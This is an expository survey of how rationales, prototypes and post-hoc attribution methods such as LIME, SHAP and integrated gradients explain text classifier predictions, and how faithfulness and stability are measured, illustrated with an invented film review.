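# Faithfulness and stability of rationale extraction, prototype matching and post-hoc attribution in text classifiers

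## What do rationales, prototypes and attributions claim about a prediction?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort product reviews into positive and negative. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) describes more serious uses, including classifiers that look for signs of suicidal thinking in social media posts and others that help identify modern slavery. The strongest classifiers are neural networks. A network turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), combines the vectors through many layers of arithmetic whose settings it learned from labelled examples, and produces a probability for each category. Someone can inspect every number in this calculation and still not know why the network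 classified a particular text as it did.

In this field, an explanation is an account of why a model made a single prediction. Some explanations are free text that a model writes to justify the label, and others show how the input would have to change for the label to flip. Attributions, rationales and prototypes instead point to existing text, in the input or the training data, as the evidence for the prediction.

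### One review, three explanations

Take an invented film review:

> The film follows a retired violinist who returns to her village for the winter. We saw it on a Tuesday in a half-empty cinema. The photography is handsome, but the story is a tedious mess.

Suppose a classifier gives this review a 94% probability of being negative. Most people would say the phrase "a tedious mess" explains that score. The first two sentences, which make up 24 of the 35 words, give background and no verdict on the film. In real reviews, more text surrounds the verdict. The film reviews in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explained predictions (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), average 774 tokens (words or pieces of words).

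Post-hoc attribution uses a separate method, applied after the classifier is trained, to give every word a score. For this review the scores might be 0.41 for "tedious", 0.30 for "mess", −0.15 for "handsome" and close to zero for everything else. They are often shown as a heat-map, with the high-scoring words in the deepest colour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision, and the other two kinds of explanation can be read the same way. Here the claim is that the prediction relied most on "tedious" and then on "mess", that "handsome" counted against it, and that the violinist and the Tuesday made next to no difference. The format also assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state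 without endorsing. It often fails in language, because "mess" contributes something different after "tedious" than after "glorious", and a single score per word can't show that difference.

A rationale is a subset of the input words, in this case probably "a tedious mess". *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) requires a rationale to be short and coherent, and to suffice by itself for nearly the same prediction as the full text. In the paper's model, a selector picks words and a predictor classifies the text using only those words. Nobody marks the right words in advance. The two parts are trained together, with penalties for prediction errors and for long or scattered selections. In one of the paper's examples, a beer review gives five stars for appearance, and the rationale should be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

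The rationale for the film review makes a stronger claim than the heat-map, which is that the predictor classified the review from three words alone and the other 32 contributed nothing to that step. But a rationale does not rank the words inside it, and this one omits "handsome", even though a reader might want to know that something counted the other way.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that scores are commonly turned into a rationale by keeping the few highest-scoring words and dropping the numbers. Two different systems may then highlight the same words. In one, the predictor received only the three highlighted words, while in the other, the classifier processed all 35 words to produce a probability and the highlighting is an estimate of which ones affected that probability.

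The third kind of explanation uses texts other than the review. A prototype is a learned vector, or set of vectors, that represents a typical case. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) encodes the input as a vector, measures its distance to each of 20 prototypes, and computes the class from those distances alone. People can't read vectors, so the user sees the training texts closest to the most influential prototypes. For the film review, one of these might be a negative review from the training data: "Gorgeous scenery, and a plot that bores you to tears."

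This explanation claims that the model classified the review as negative because its encoding lay near a certain prototype, and that the older review shows what that prototype represents. It doesn't show which words caused the match. Both reviews complain about the story and praise the pictures, so the explanation doesn't establish that the complaint caused the match, though a reader will naturally assume it did.

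### Built in or computed afterwards

Rationale extraction and prototype matching are built into the classifier, which cannot make a prediction without its selector or prototypes. Post-hoc attribution is applied to a trained classifier and does not change it. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim of the built-in approach as an explanation that is inseparable from the computation.

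Its best-known advocate is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to explaining one model with a second, simpler one that imitates it, because the two can make the same predictions for different reasons. Her example is a program that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such programs use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because race correlates with both, an imitation could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule that mentions race, and a defendant given that rule would be misinformed about how the program reached its result. Rudin adds that an explanation that agreed perfectly with the original model would be the original model, so any such explanation must be wrong somewhere.

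She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, though her evidence comes mostly from structured data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past crimes, which text lacks. Das and colleagues report one result for text, from a task of spotting propaganda in news sentences. Their prototype model scored 0.75 on macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight), the same as BART-large, the ordinary language model it is built on. A plainer version, without their special prototype for the "no propaganda" class, scored 0.62. So making a model interpretable need not reduce its accuracy, at least on that task, but it took some extra engineering to prevent a loss.

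The argument for post-hoc methods is that most classifiers already exist and were not built to explain their predictions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that attribution needs no retraining. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also wanted methods that work on any classifier, so that a developer can compare very different models in the same terms. Their method, LIME, deletes words at random, records how the classifier's output changes, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as the words' scores.

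"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME, a post-hoc attribution method, to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. In the post examined, the high scores went to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. A developer who saw only the accuracy figure would probably have deployed the classifier. Word counts from the training data support the explanation independently, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Most explanations come without such a check.

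Post-hoc methods in general have this weakness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) agrees that they can succeed in principle but finds no guarantee that they will, because standard training does not require the classifier to support them.

Advocates of built-in explanations often write as if the approach guarantees faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues say that models which pass only selected snippets to the classifier give faithful explanations by construction, and Das and colleagues call explanations from their prototypes "faithful by design". Jacovi and Goldberg disagree, arguing that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody has tested it, and that the tests should be the same ones that post-hoc methods face.

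A quantity can be part of a model's computation and still mislead as an explanation, as happened with attention weights. These are the numbers that determine how much each position in the text contributes to the next stage of a network's computation. They take part in the prediction as fully as any selector does, and for some years researchers read them as explanations. Later experiments cast doubt on that reading. DeYoung and colleagues suggest a likely reason, which is that earlier layers have already mixed the words together by the time the weights apply, so a large weight at one word's position may reflect information from elsewhere in the sentence. The same caution applies to newer designs such as SCOUT, a span-selecting model presented in 2026 as giving better explanations than post-hoc methods.

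### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that much of the earlier work conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process or, more literally, what its prediction depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either quality without the other.

Suppose that in the film review example, people in the training data who mentioned empty cinemas nearly always went on to complain about the film, and the classifier learned this shortcut. It calls the review negative because of "half-empty". An explanation that highlights "a tedious mess" would satisfy readers but misstate the reason for the prediction. The correct explanation highlights "half-empty", even though that would look absurd to a reader. It is also far more useful, because it lets users predict that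 the classifier will fail on a warm review that mentions an empty cinema.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a more extreme hypothetical case, in which a system shows heat-maps that highlight random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions that come with better-looking heat-maps, and their decisions improve, even though the heat-maps are by design unrelated to how the classifier reached its answers. This system would succeed in a trial with human users, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

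The rule changes how one should read some well-known results. Lei and colleagues report that 96.3% of the words their model selected to explain ratings of a beer's appearance were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance. This is an impressive result for plausibility, since the selector found the words a person would have found, but it does not show how the predictor used them.

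How much the difference matters depends on the reader. Someone browsing film reviews loses little by a false explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg take the case of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible explanation and assumes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. For the judge, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of American lenders, who must state their principal reasons when they turn down a credit application. If a model made the decision, those reasons must be the ones the model actually used.

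Few explanations will be perfectly faithful, because all of them leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness judged by degree, so that a method could count as faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. They leave open how to quantify this.

### Stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, or when the same method runs again on the same input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, require that similar inputs not lead to substantially different explanations. If changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in the review leaves the classifier's output at 94% but moves the top score from "tedious" to "village", anyone who saw both heat-maps would have reason to doubt both. Scores can also change between runs when a method involves chance. LIME, for example, chooses its deletions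 at random, so two runs on the same text may give different scores.

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) reports that very small changes to the input could drastically alter the explanations from LIME and SHAP, two scoring methods, even when the model itself was stable. Some of the tests added faint random noise to the input. This has no direct counterpart in text, where even the smallest edit changes a character or a word.

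Stability is of little use on its own. A method that always highlights the last three words of a review is perfectly stable, and on the film review it would even pick out "a tedious mess" without using the classifier.

A faithful explanation can also change between nearly identical inputs. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree's first question splits on the value of one feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, at 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, and from there the tree may use different features. A correct explanation therefore has to change between them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common test that counts a method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. A correct explanation of the tree would fail this test if both branches ended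 in the same label.

Users have good reason to want explanations that are both stable and faithful. An unstable explanation of one review is no guide to similar reviews, and users can't interpret a change in an explanation unless it is faithful. If the highlighted word changes from "tedious" to "village" between two similar reviews, the heat-maps would look the same whether the classifier is erratic and needs repair or the scoring method is just noisy.

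## How is faithfulness measured?

Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they test explanations by experimenting on the classifier. If an explanation is faithful, changing the words it identifies as important should change the output substantially. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, trace six common measures of faithfulness to this principle.

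The two most widely used come from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Both start from a rationale and follow the probability, p, of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction weakened when the rationale was removed. For sufficiency, a lower score is better, since it means the rationale alone supports the prediction almost as well as the full text does.

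The film review from the previous section illustrates both measures, using invented probabilities. The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.94 for the full review, 0.40 without "a tedious mess", and 0.90 for those three words alone. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.54 (0.94 − 0.40) and sufficiency is 0.04 (0.94 − 0.90), both good results.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree. If the review had called the story "a tedious mess and a dreadful bore", cutting the first insult would leave the second, and the probability might stay at 0.91. Comprehensiveness would drop to 0.03, although "a tedious mess" would be as sufficient as before. Sufficiency can also mislead, because a "rationale" consisting of the entire review scores exactly zero but explains nothing.

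### Averages and curves

A post-hoc method ranks words, and a single cut-off would test only one point in the ranking. DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn, measure the fall in probability each time and average the results. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a 35-word review, the cut-offs fall at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 18 words, rounding up. The formula also includes a sixth term, for no words selected.

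| Top-ranked words | p without them | Fall | p with only them | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 18 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.02 |

The falls in the first column average 0.42, which is the AOPC comprehensiveness. Those in the second average 0.10, which is the AOPC sufficiency. Most of that 0.10 comes from the top row, where the text is empty and the fall is the same for every explanation of this review. The value at the bottom is negative because the 18 words leave out "handsome", which has the lowest score, and the classifier is surer that the review is negative without that compliment.

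Deletion and insertion AUC use the same two experiments but continue until every word has been deleted or restored. Deletion AUC is the area under the curve of p as words are deleted from most to least important. A good ranking makes p drop early, so a smaller area is better. Insertion AUC starts from an empty text and restores words in the same order, and a larger area is better. If we join the invented points above with straight lines, ending the deletion curve at the empty text and the insertion curve at the full text, the deletion AUC is 0.38 and the insertion AUC is 0.93.

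Half of that deletion area comes from the 17 lowest-ranked words, which hardly anyone would consult as an explanation. ERASER's cut-offs put much more weight on the top of the ranking. Some authors, including Zhou and Shah, instead average over every word, which makes comprehensiveness equal to p(full text) minus the deletion AUC, apart from rounding at the ends. Two papers can therefore use "comprehensiveness" for different averages. The scores also aren't comparable between classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) found that the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same data.

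An AOPC score needs a reference point, and ERASER provides one by assigning random scores to words. On its film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores on the same classifier. DeYoung and colleagues did not calculate either measure for models that select words before classifying, because they assumed those models were already faithful. They therefore did not compare the faithfulness of built-in and post-hoc explanations.

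### From scores to a rationale

To compare a heat-map with a selected rationale, researchers have to choose how many of the scored words to keep. One rule keeps the top k words. ERASER sets k for each dataset to the average length of the rationales that people marked in it. Another rule keeps the smallest set of words whose scores add up to a given share of the total, such as 90%.

The choice can matter more than the scores. In the heat-map for the film review, "tedious" scores 0.41 and "mess" 0.30. Suppose "story" scores 0.04, "but" scores 0.03, and each of the 30 remaining words apart from "handsome" scores 0.004. With k = 2, the rationale is "tedious mess", which has a comprehensiveness of 0.54 and a sufficiency of 0.04 in the table.

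If the 90% rule counts only positive scores, the total is 0.90 and the rationale must account for 0.81 of it. The top four words account for 0.78. Covering the remaining 0.03 takes eight of the 30 background words, which are tied, so "village" and "Tuesday" may well be among the eight. If p is 0.31 without these 12 words and 0.95 with only them, adding the background words raises comprehensiveness to 0.63 and improves sufficiency to −0.01.

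Suppose a second attribution method ranks the words in the same order but gives "tedious" and "mess" 95% of the total between them. Its AOPC is identical, because AOPC depends only on the order. Under the 90% rule it keeps two words and gets 0.54, while the first method, which spread its scores over the background words, gets 0.63. A top-k cut avoids this problem, but it forces the same rationale length on a review with one damning word and a review with ten. Whichever rule a study uses, its comparison means little unless the competing rationales are about equally long.

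Real data show the same tendency. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, used social media posts in which several annotators had highlighted the words that made a post hateful or offensive. They built one rationale from the words any annotator had marked and another from only the words all annotators had marked. The longer version had the better sufficiency score on all four classifiers tested. Kamp and colleagues take this as support for including disputed words. It may be, but longer rationales would tend to score better anyway.

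### Text with words missing

Cutting "tedious" and "mess" from the review leaves a sentence that ends "but the story is a". The classifier learned from whole reviews, and hardly any of them end like that. So p might fall because the evidence is gone or because the text is strange.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that if removing words lowers a particular trained classifier's probability, the removal is clearly the cause. The problem is that people take an importance score to show what the classifier learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output may depend on things nobody meant to matter, such as the random numbers from which training began.

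Their example is a classifier that learned the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score a word, the method replaces it with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. The altered input is therefore always a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training. If the classifier happens to rate this token 90% positive, "delightful" will seem to contribute almost nothing. If a different random initialization had led to a rating of 10%, the same word would seem decisive.

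How one removes a word also matters. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two classification tasks. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and compared how accurate the models remained under five removal methods. Replacing words with the mask token and hiding them from the network's attention did best. Deleting words outright, the usual practice in evaluations such as ERASER's, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more with RoBERTa on film-review sentences. The most natural-looking option, filling each gap with likely words and averaging the predictions, was regularly more than ten points worse than the best.

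Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, which deletes the supposedly important features from the dataset, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures how far accuracy drops. The altered inputs are then normal inputs for the new classifier. But ROAR evaluates a large batch of explanations at once, as Hase and colleagues note, and cannot show whether the explanation of one review is faithful. It also tests a different classifier from the one that made the predictions, and the new one may learn to use words that the original did not use.

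The other remedy is to make incomplete text a normal part of training from the start. Hase and colleagues add to each training batch a copy of every text with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Across six datasets this cost 0.7 points of accuracy on average, and it improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* uses a similar recipe:

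 half of each batch stays whole, and the other half loses anything from none to all of its words. That 2023 paper includes a neat check. With every word hidden, a sensible classifier should fall back on the commonest class. Classifiers with ordinary training did worse than that, while those trained on masked text managed it. The price was roughly twice as many passes through the training data, and training was unstable on two of the tasks.

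When Hase and colleagues searched for the best-scoring rationales, classifiers trained this way had lower comprehensiveness on every dataset, by up to 24 points out of 100. They suggest that strange inputs make it easy to find some set of words whose removal sends the probability to an extreme, so the high scores on ordinary classifiers partly reflect the strangeness of the inputs. But post-hoc attribution is usually applied to a classifier already in use, when it is too late to train it differently. Kamp and colleagues found that deleting and masking words gave similar sufficiency scores on their four classifiers, which suggests that the choice between the two matters little for that score but doesn't show that either produces normal inputs.

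### Explainers that optimise the measure

Occlusion, one of the simplest attribution methods, scores each word by how much the output falls when that word is removed. One of the measures that Zhou and Shah examine also removes each word in turn, then checks whether the falls correspond to the method's scores. Occlusion gets a perfect 1.0 on this measure by definition, because the method and the measure are the same calculation, so the score doesn't show whether occlusion is a good explanation.

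Zhou and Shah show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also be optimised, though less trivially. Their search tries each word as the most important one, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, extends each by another word, and repeats until every word is ranked. On a sentiment classifier and sentences averaging 19 words, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. LIME, the best of the established methods, reached 0.682 and 0.033 and took slightly longer. If these two metrics define the quality of an explanation, there is no reason to use any method other than the search.

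Hase and colleagues got a similar but stronger result. They allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the classifier per explanation. Random search, which draws sets of words at random and keeps the one that scores best, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

A search for high-scoring rankings could exploit quirks of the formula or the classifier. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah tested for this and found little sign of it. Their optimised rankings needed the fewest deletions to flip a prediction, 25.2% of the words compared with 28.1% for LIME. The rankings also held up about as well as others when the researchers shuffled them with random noise.

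Those checks still consist of deleting words and watching the output. A more independent test uses data in which the words that reveal the label are known in advance. Zhou and Shah gave sentences random labels, then inserted a word such as "terrible" or "excellent" to match, so that only a classifier relying on the inserted words could do well. The optimised rankings, LIME and occlusion all found single inserted words perfectly. With inserted sentences, the optimised rankings did best in one version of the test (0.92 of the top-ranked words were correct, against 0.84 for LIME) and slightly worse than LIME in another (0.67 against 0.72). Plain gradients, which score a word by how sensitive the output is to small changes in its vector, got 0.70 in that second version, although they had come last of the established methods on comprehensiveness by a wide margin, at 0.327.

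Optimising the measure doesn't seem to ruin explanations, but methods that score higher on it don't reliably do better in cases with a known answer. LIME and occlusion both work by deleting words, so a deletion-based score favours them over gradients regardless of which is more faithful. Zhou and Shah would rather judge explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as spotting a classifier's false shortcuts.

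### What the surrounding text contributes

Sufficiency compares a rationale with the full text, so it depends on the words outside the rationale as well as those inside. Kamp and colleagues investigated what sufficiency captures, using six datasets in which the evidence for each label was already marked. They trained four small language models on each dataset, three times each with different random starts. They also trained versions with an added penalty that pushed the model's attention towards the marked words.

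They expected models to correctly classify texts with low (good) sufficiency scores, which they thought would contain the most informative rationales. The averages for whole datasets were inconclusive. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency and the benefit of the added training was −0.49, which is not statistically significant with six data points. The results for individual texts were the opposite of what they expected. On the task where the added training had helped BERT most, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

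Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how the rationale and its context interact, and they propose renaming it "contextual impact". Some of the pattern may simply follow from how the score is calculated. They illustrate the score with the correct label's probability, whereas ERASER uses the predicted label's. The correct label's probability can only fall far if it was high for the full text, in which case the classifier's prediction was probably right.

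Their broader point doesn't depend on the 62-point gap. On the same marked words, BERT's average scores were positive across the tasks and ModernBERT's were negative overall, so a sufficiency of 0.04 depends on the classifier as well as the rationale. Sufficiency still works for its ordinary use, which is comparing two rationales from one review on one classifier. p(full text) is then the same for both, so their sufficiency scores differ only by the difference in the probabilities the classifier gives when it sees each rationale alone.

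### Opposite rankings

Even for the same text and classifier, the measures can rank explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small constructed case. They add a third measure, infidelity, which treats the scores as predictions of how the output will change when the inputs are altered, and averages the squared errors. In their case, the alterations remove one input at a time.

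The case can be treated as a four-word text, with the numbers rescaled to probabilities. The full text has a probability of 1.00. Removing the words one at a time lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is each explanation's two top-scoring words.

| Explanation | Scores for words 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
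|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different explanation does best on each measure. A's scores match the four single-word falls exactly, so its infidelity is zero, while C's scores are wrong for every word. But A's rationale is words 1 and 2, and removing both leaves a probability of 0.30, for a comprehensiveness of 0.70. C's rationale is words 3 and 4, and removing both leaves only 0.05, for a comprehensiveness of 0.95. Words 3 and 4 matter little individually but a great deal together, which an experiment that removes single words can't detect. Removing words never raises the classifier's output, so the example doesn't rely on a perverse classifier.

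A constructed case shows only that reversals are possible. ERASER's results suggest that they also occur in practice. Gradient scores beat attention weights on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention weights had better sufficiency in five. The sufficiency margins in those five were at most 0.015, so this is weak evidence of a real difference between the methods. Still, a study reporting only one of the two measures could have named either method the winner, depending on the measure.

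Shanklin and colleagues think better measurement alone won't settle such disputes, because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and accuracy needs a definite claim to check. Highlighting "a tedious mess" might mean that the prediction depended on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency the second. The highlighting doesn't show which claim is meant, so the choice has to depend on how people will use the explanation. Someone checking whether a moderation system would have let a post through without a certain phrase needs the first claim to be true, while a moderator who reads only the highlighted passage is relying on the second.

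The main case is the notice that American lenders send to rejected applicants. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points by themselves, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A bank's proposed method splits the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

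That counts against splitting joint effects if the notice is meant to help people find mistakes. Scoring each factor by what correcting it alone would achieve has the opposite flaw. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one changes nothing, so both factors score zero. Shanklin and colleagues ask the lender to state the notice's purpose and justify the measure on that basis, but they don't offer a formula that avoids both flaws.

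## How do post-hoc methods score words, and where do the scores mislead?

The bank's method splits a joint effect equally, as Shapley values do. Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME are among the best-known post-hoc methods for text. All three measure how a classifier behaves on many altered versions of a text and reduce the results to one number per word. They use different altered versions and combine the results differently, so they can give the same word different scores even when every score is computed correctly.

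### Integrated gradients

Plain gradients measure how steeply the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly. They mislead when the predicted probability is already close to its ceiling, a problem researchers call saturation. Once "tedious" has helped push the probability that high, weakening the word slightly barely changes the output, so its gradient is near zero even though it may account for most of the prediction.

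Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by measuring the slope at many points. The user first picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For text, they suggest vectors made entirely of zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text, blending in all the words at the same rate, and records the slopes along the way. A word's score is its average slope multiplied by the distance its vector has moved:

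scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here f is the classifier's output, x is the real text, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. The formula gives a value for each number in a word's vector, and the word's score is the sum of these values. In practice, software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points.

The scores for all the words add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If the baseline gets 0.50 and the film review gets 0.94, the 35 scores must total 0.44. The scores in the invented heat-map from the first section total 0.75, so they could not have come from integrated gradients with that baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, value completeness because it gives the size and sign of a score a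 meaning. Here, a score of 0.2 means that the method attributes 0.2 of the 0.44 change in output to that word.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with identical outputs on every input receive identical scores, even if they compute those outputs differently. Several proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a given set of such rules. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs therefore don't establish that a straight line from a row of zeros is the right path for scoring the words in a film review.

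### LIME

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works even when nobody outside the company that owns the classifier can compute a slope. To fit its weighted sum to the outputs for randomly shortened texts, LIME chooses the numbers φ₀ to φₙ that minimise

Σ w(z) × [f(z) − (φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ)]²

where z is an altered text, zⱼ is 1 if word j is still there and 0 if it is gone, and the sum runs over all the altered texts. The weight w(z) is larger for texts closer to the original, because Ribeiro and colleagues want the sum to imitate the classifier around this one review and don't expect it to work elsewhere. The fitted φⱼ is word j's score.

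The fit is a compromise over many texts and may not be exact for the original review, so LIME's scores need not add up to any particular change in the output.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the words are the players and the classifier's output is the winnings. Imagine adding the words of a review to an empty text one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output changes when "tedious" arrives. The Shapley value of "tedious" is the average of that change over all possible orders:

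scoreᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with word i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, n is the number of words in the text, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods. It showed that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the scores must account for the actual output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

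The 35-word review has about 34 billion subsets. The exact calculation is NP-hard, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes, so no known algorithm stays fast as texts get longer. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose approximation, runs the classifier on a sample of subsets and then fits a weighted regression, as *X-SHAP* (2020) describes. The regression has the same form as LIME's but uses different weights. It must match the classifier's output exactly on the full text and the empty text, and it gives more weight to subsets that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words.

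### Two words that do the same job

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 1 if a review contains "tedious" or "dreary", and 0 if it contains neither. In the review "The story is tedious and dreary", deleting either adjective leaves the probability at 1 because the other remains. Single-word deletion therefore scores both words zero, although together they account for the whole prediction.

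The Shapley calculation depends only on whether "tedious" or "dreary" comes first. Whichever comes first raises the output by 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each word scores 0.5.

A second classifier calls the review negative only if both words are present. Deleting either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. But the Shapley values are still 0.5 each, because whichever word is added second gets the full credit. The table compares the methods on the two classifiers. The gradient methods need an output for partly present words, so the table uses the simplest smooth versions of the classifiers, t + d − td for the first and td for the second, where t and d are the amounts of "tedious" and "dreary", from 0 to 1.

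| Method | Score of each word if either suffices | Score of each word if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the full text | 0 | 1 |
| Single-word deletion | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, altered texts weighted equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME, weight halved for each deleted word | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All these numbers are correct. A deletion score is the effect of removing one word alone, and a Shapley value is the word's average effect over all the partial texts. When two words each score 0.5, removing one would leave the first classifier's probability unchanged and reduce the second's to zero, though a reader might reasonably expect it to halve. Edin and colleagues use the either-word case to show that one common test of scores is impossible to satisfy. The test requires the scores to add up to the total effect, which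 is 1, and each score to equal the effect of removing its own word, which is 0.

The two LIME rows differ only in a setting that users rarely look at. With equal weights, the fitted sum also predicts a probability of 1.25 for the full review under the first classifier, although a probability can't exceed 1.

Splitting credit can also change which word ranks first. Suppose a review contains three insults and the word "refund". The insults raise the probability that the review is negative by 0.6, whether one or all three are present, and "refund" raises it by another 0.25. Each insult then scores 0.2 and "refund" scores 0.25. Someone who keeps only the top word as the rationale will report "refund", although the insults together matter more than twice as much.

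### Baselines, samples and missing words

Integrated gradients scores are only as informative as the baseline they are measured against. Suppose a classifier gives a 35-word text a probability of 0.94, a row of zeros 0.50 and a row of mask tokens 0.20. The words' scores then sum to 0.44 with the zero baseline and 0.74 with the mask baseline. Both sums equal the difference between the text's probability and the baseline's, which is all that completeness requires, so completeness can't show which baseline is better. Some classifiers also have no natural baseline. GPT-2 has neither a mask token nor a padding token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token instead.

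LIME and Kernel SHAP scores depend heavily on how many altered texts the user runs through the classifier. LIME's sum for the film review has 36 unknowns, one per word plus φ₀. With fewer than 36 altered texts, many different sets of scores fit the outputs equally well, and the software's defaults determine which set the user sees. Integrated gradients can be similarly unreliable if the output jumps within a short stretch of the path and the software checks too few points. Completeness does help here, since scores that don't add up to f(x) − f(x′) reveal the problem.

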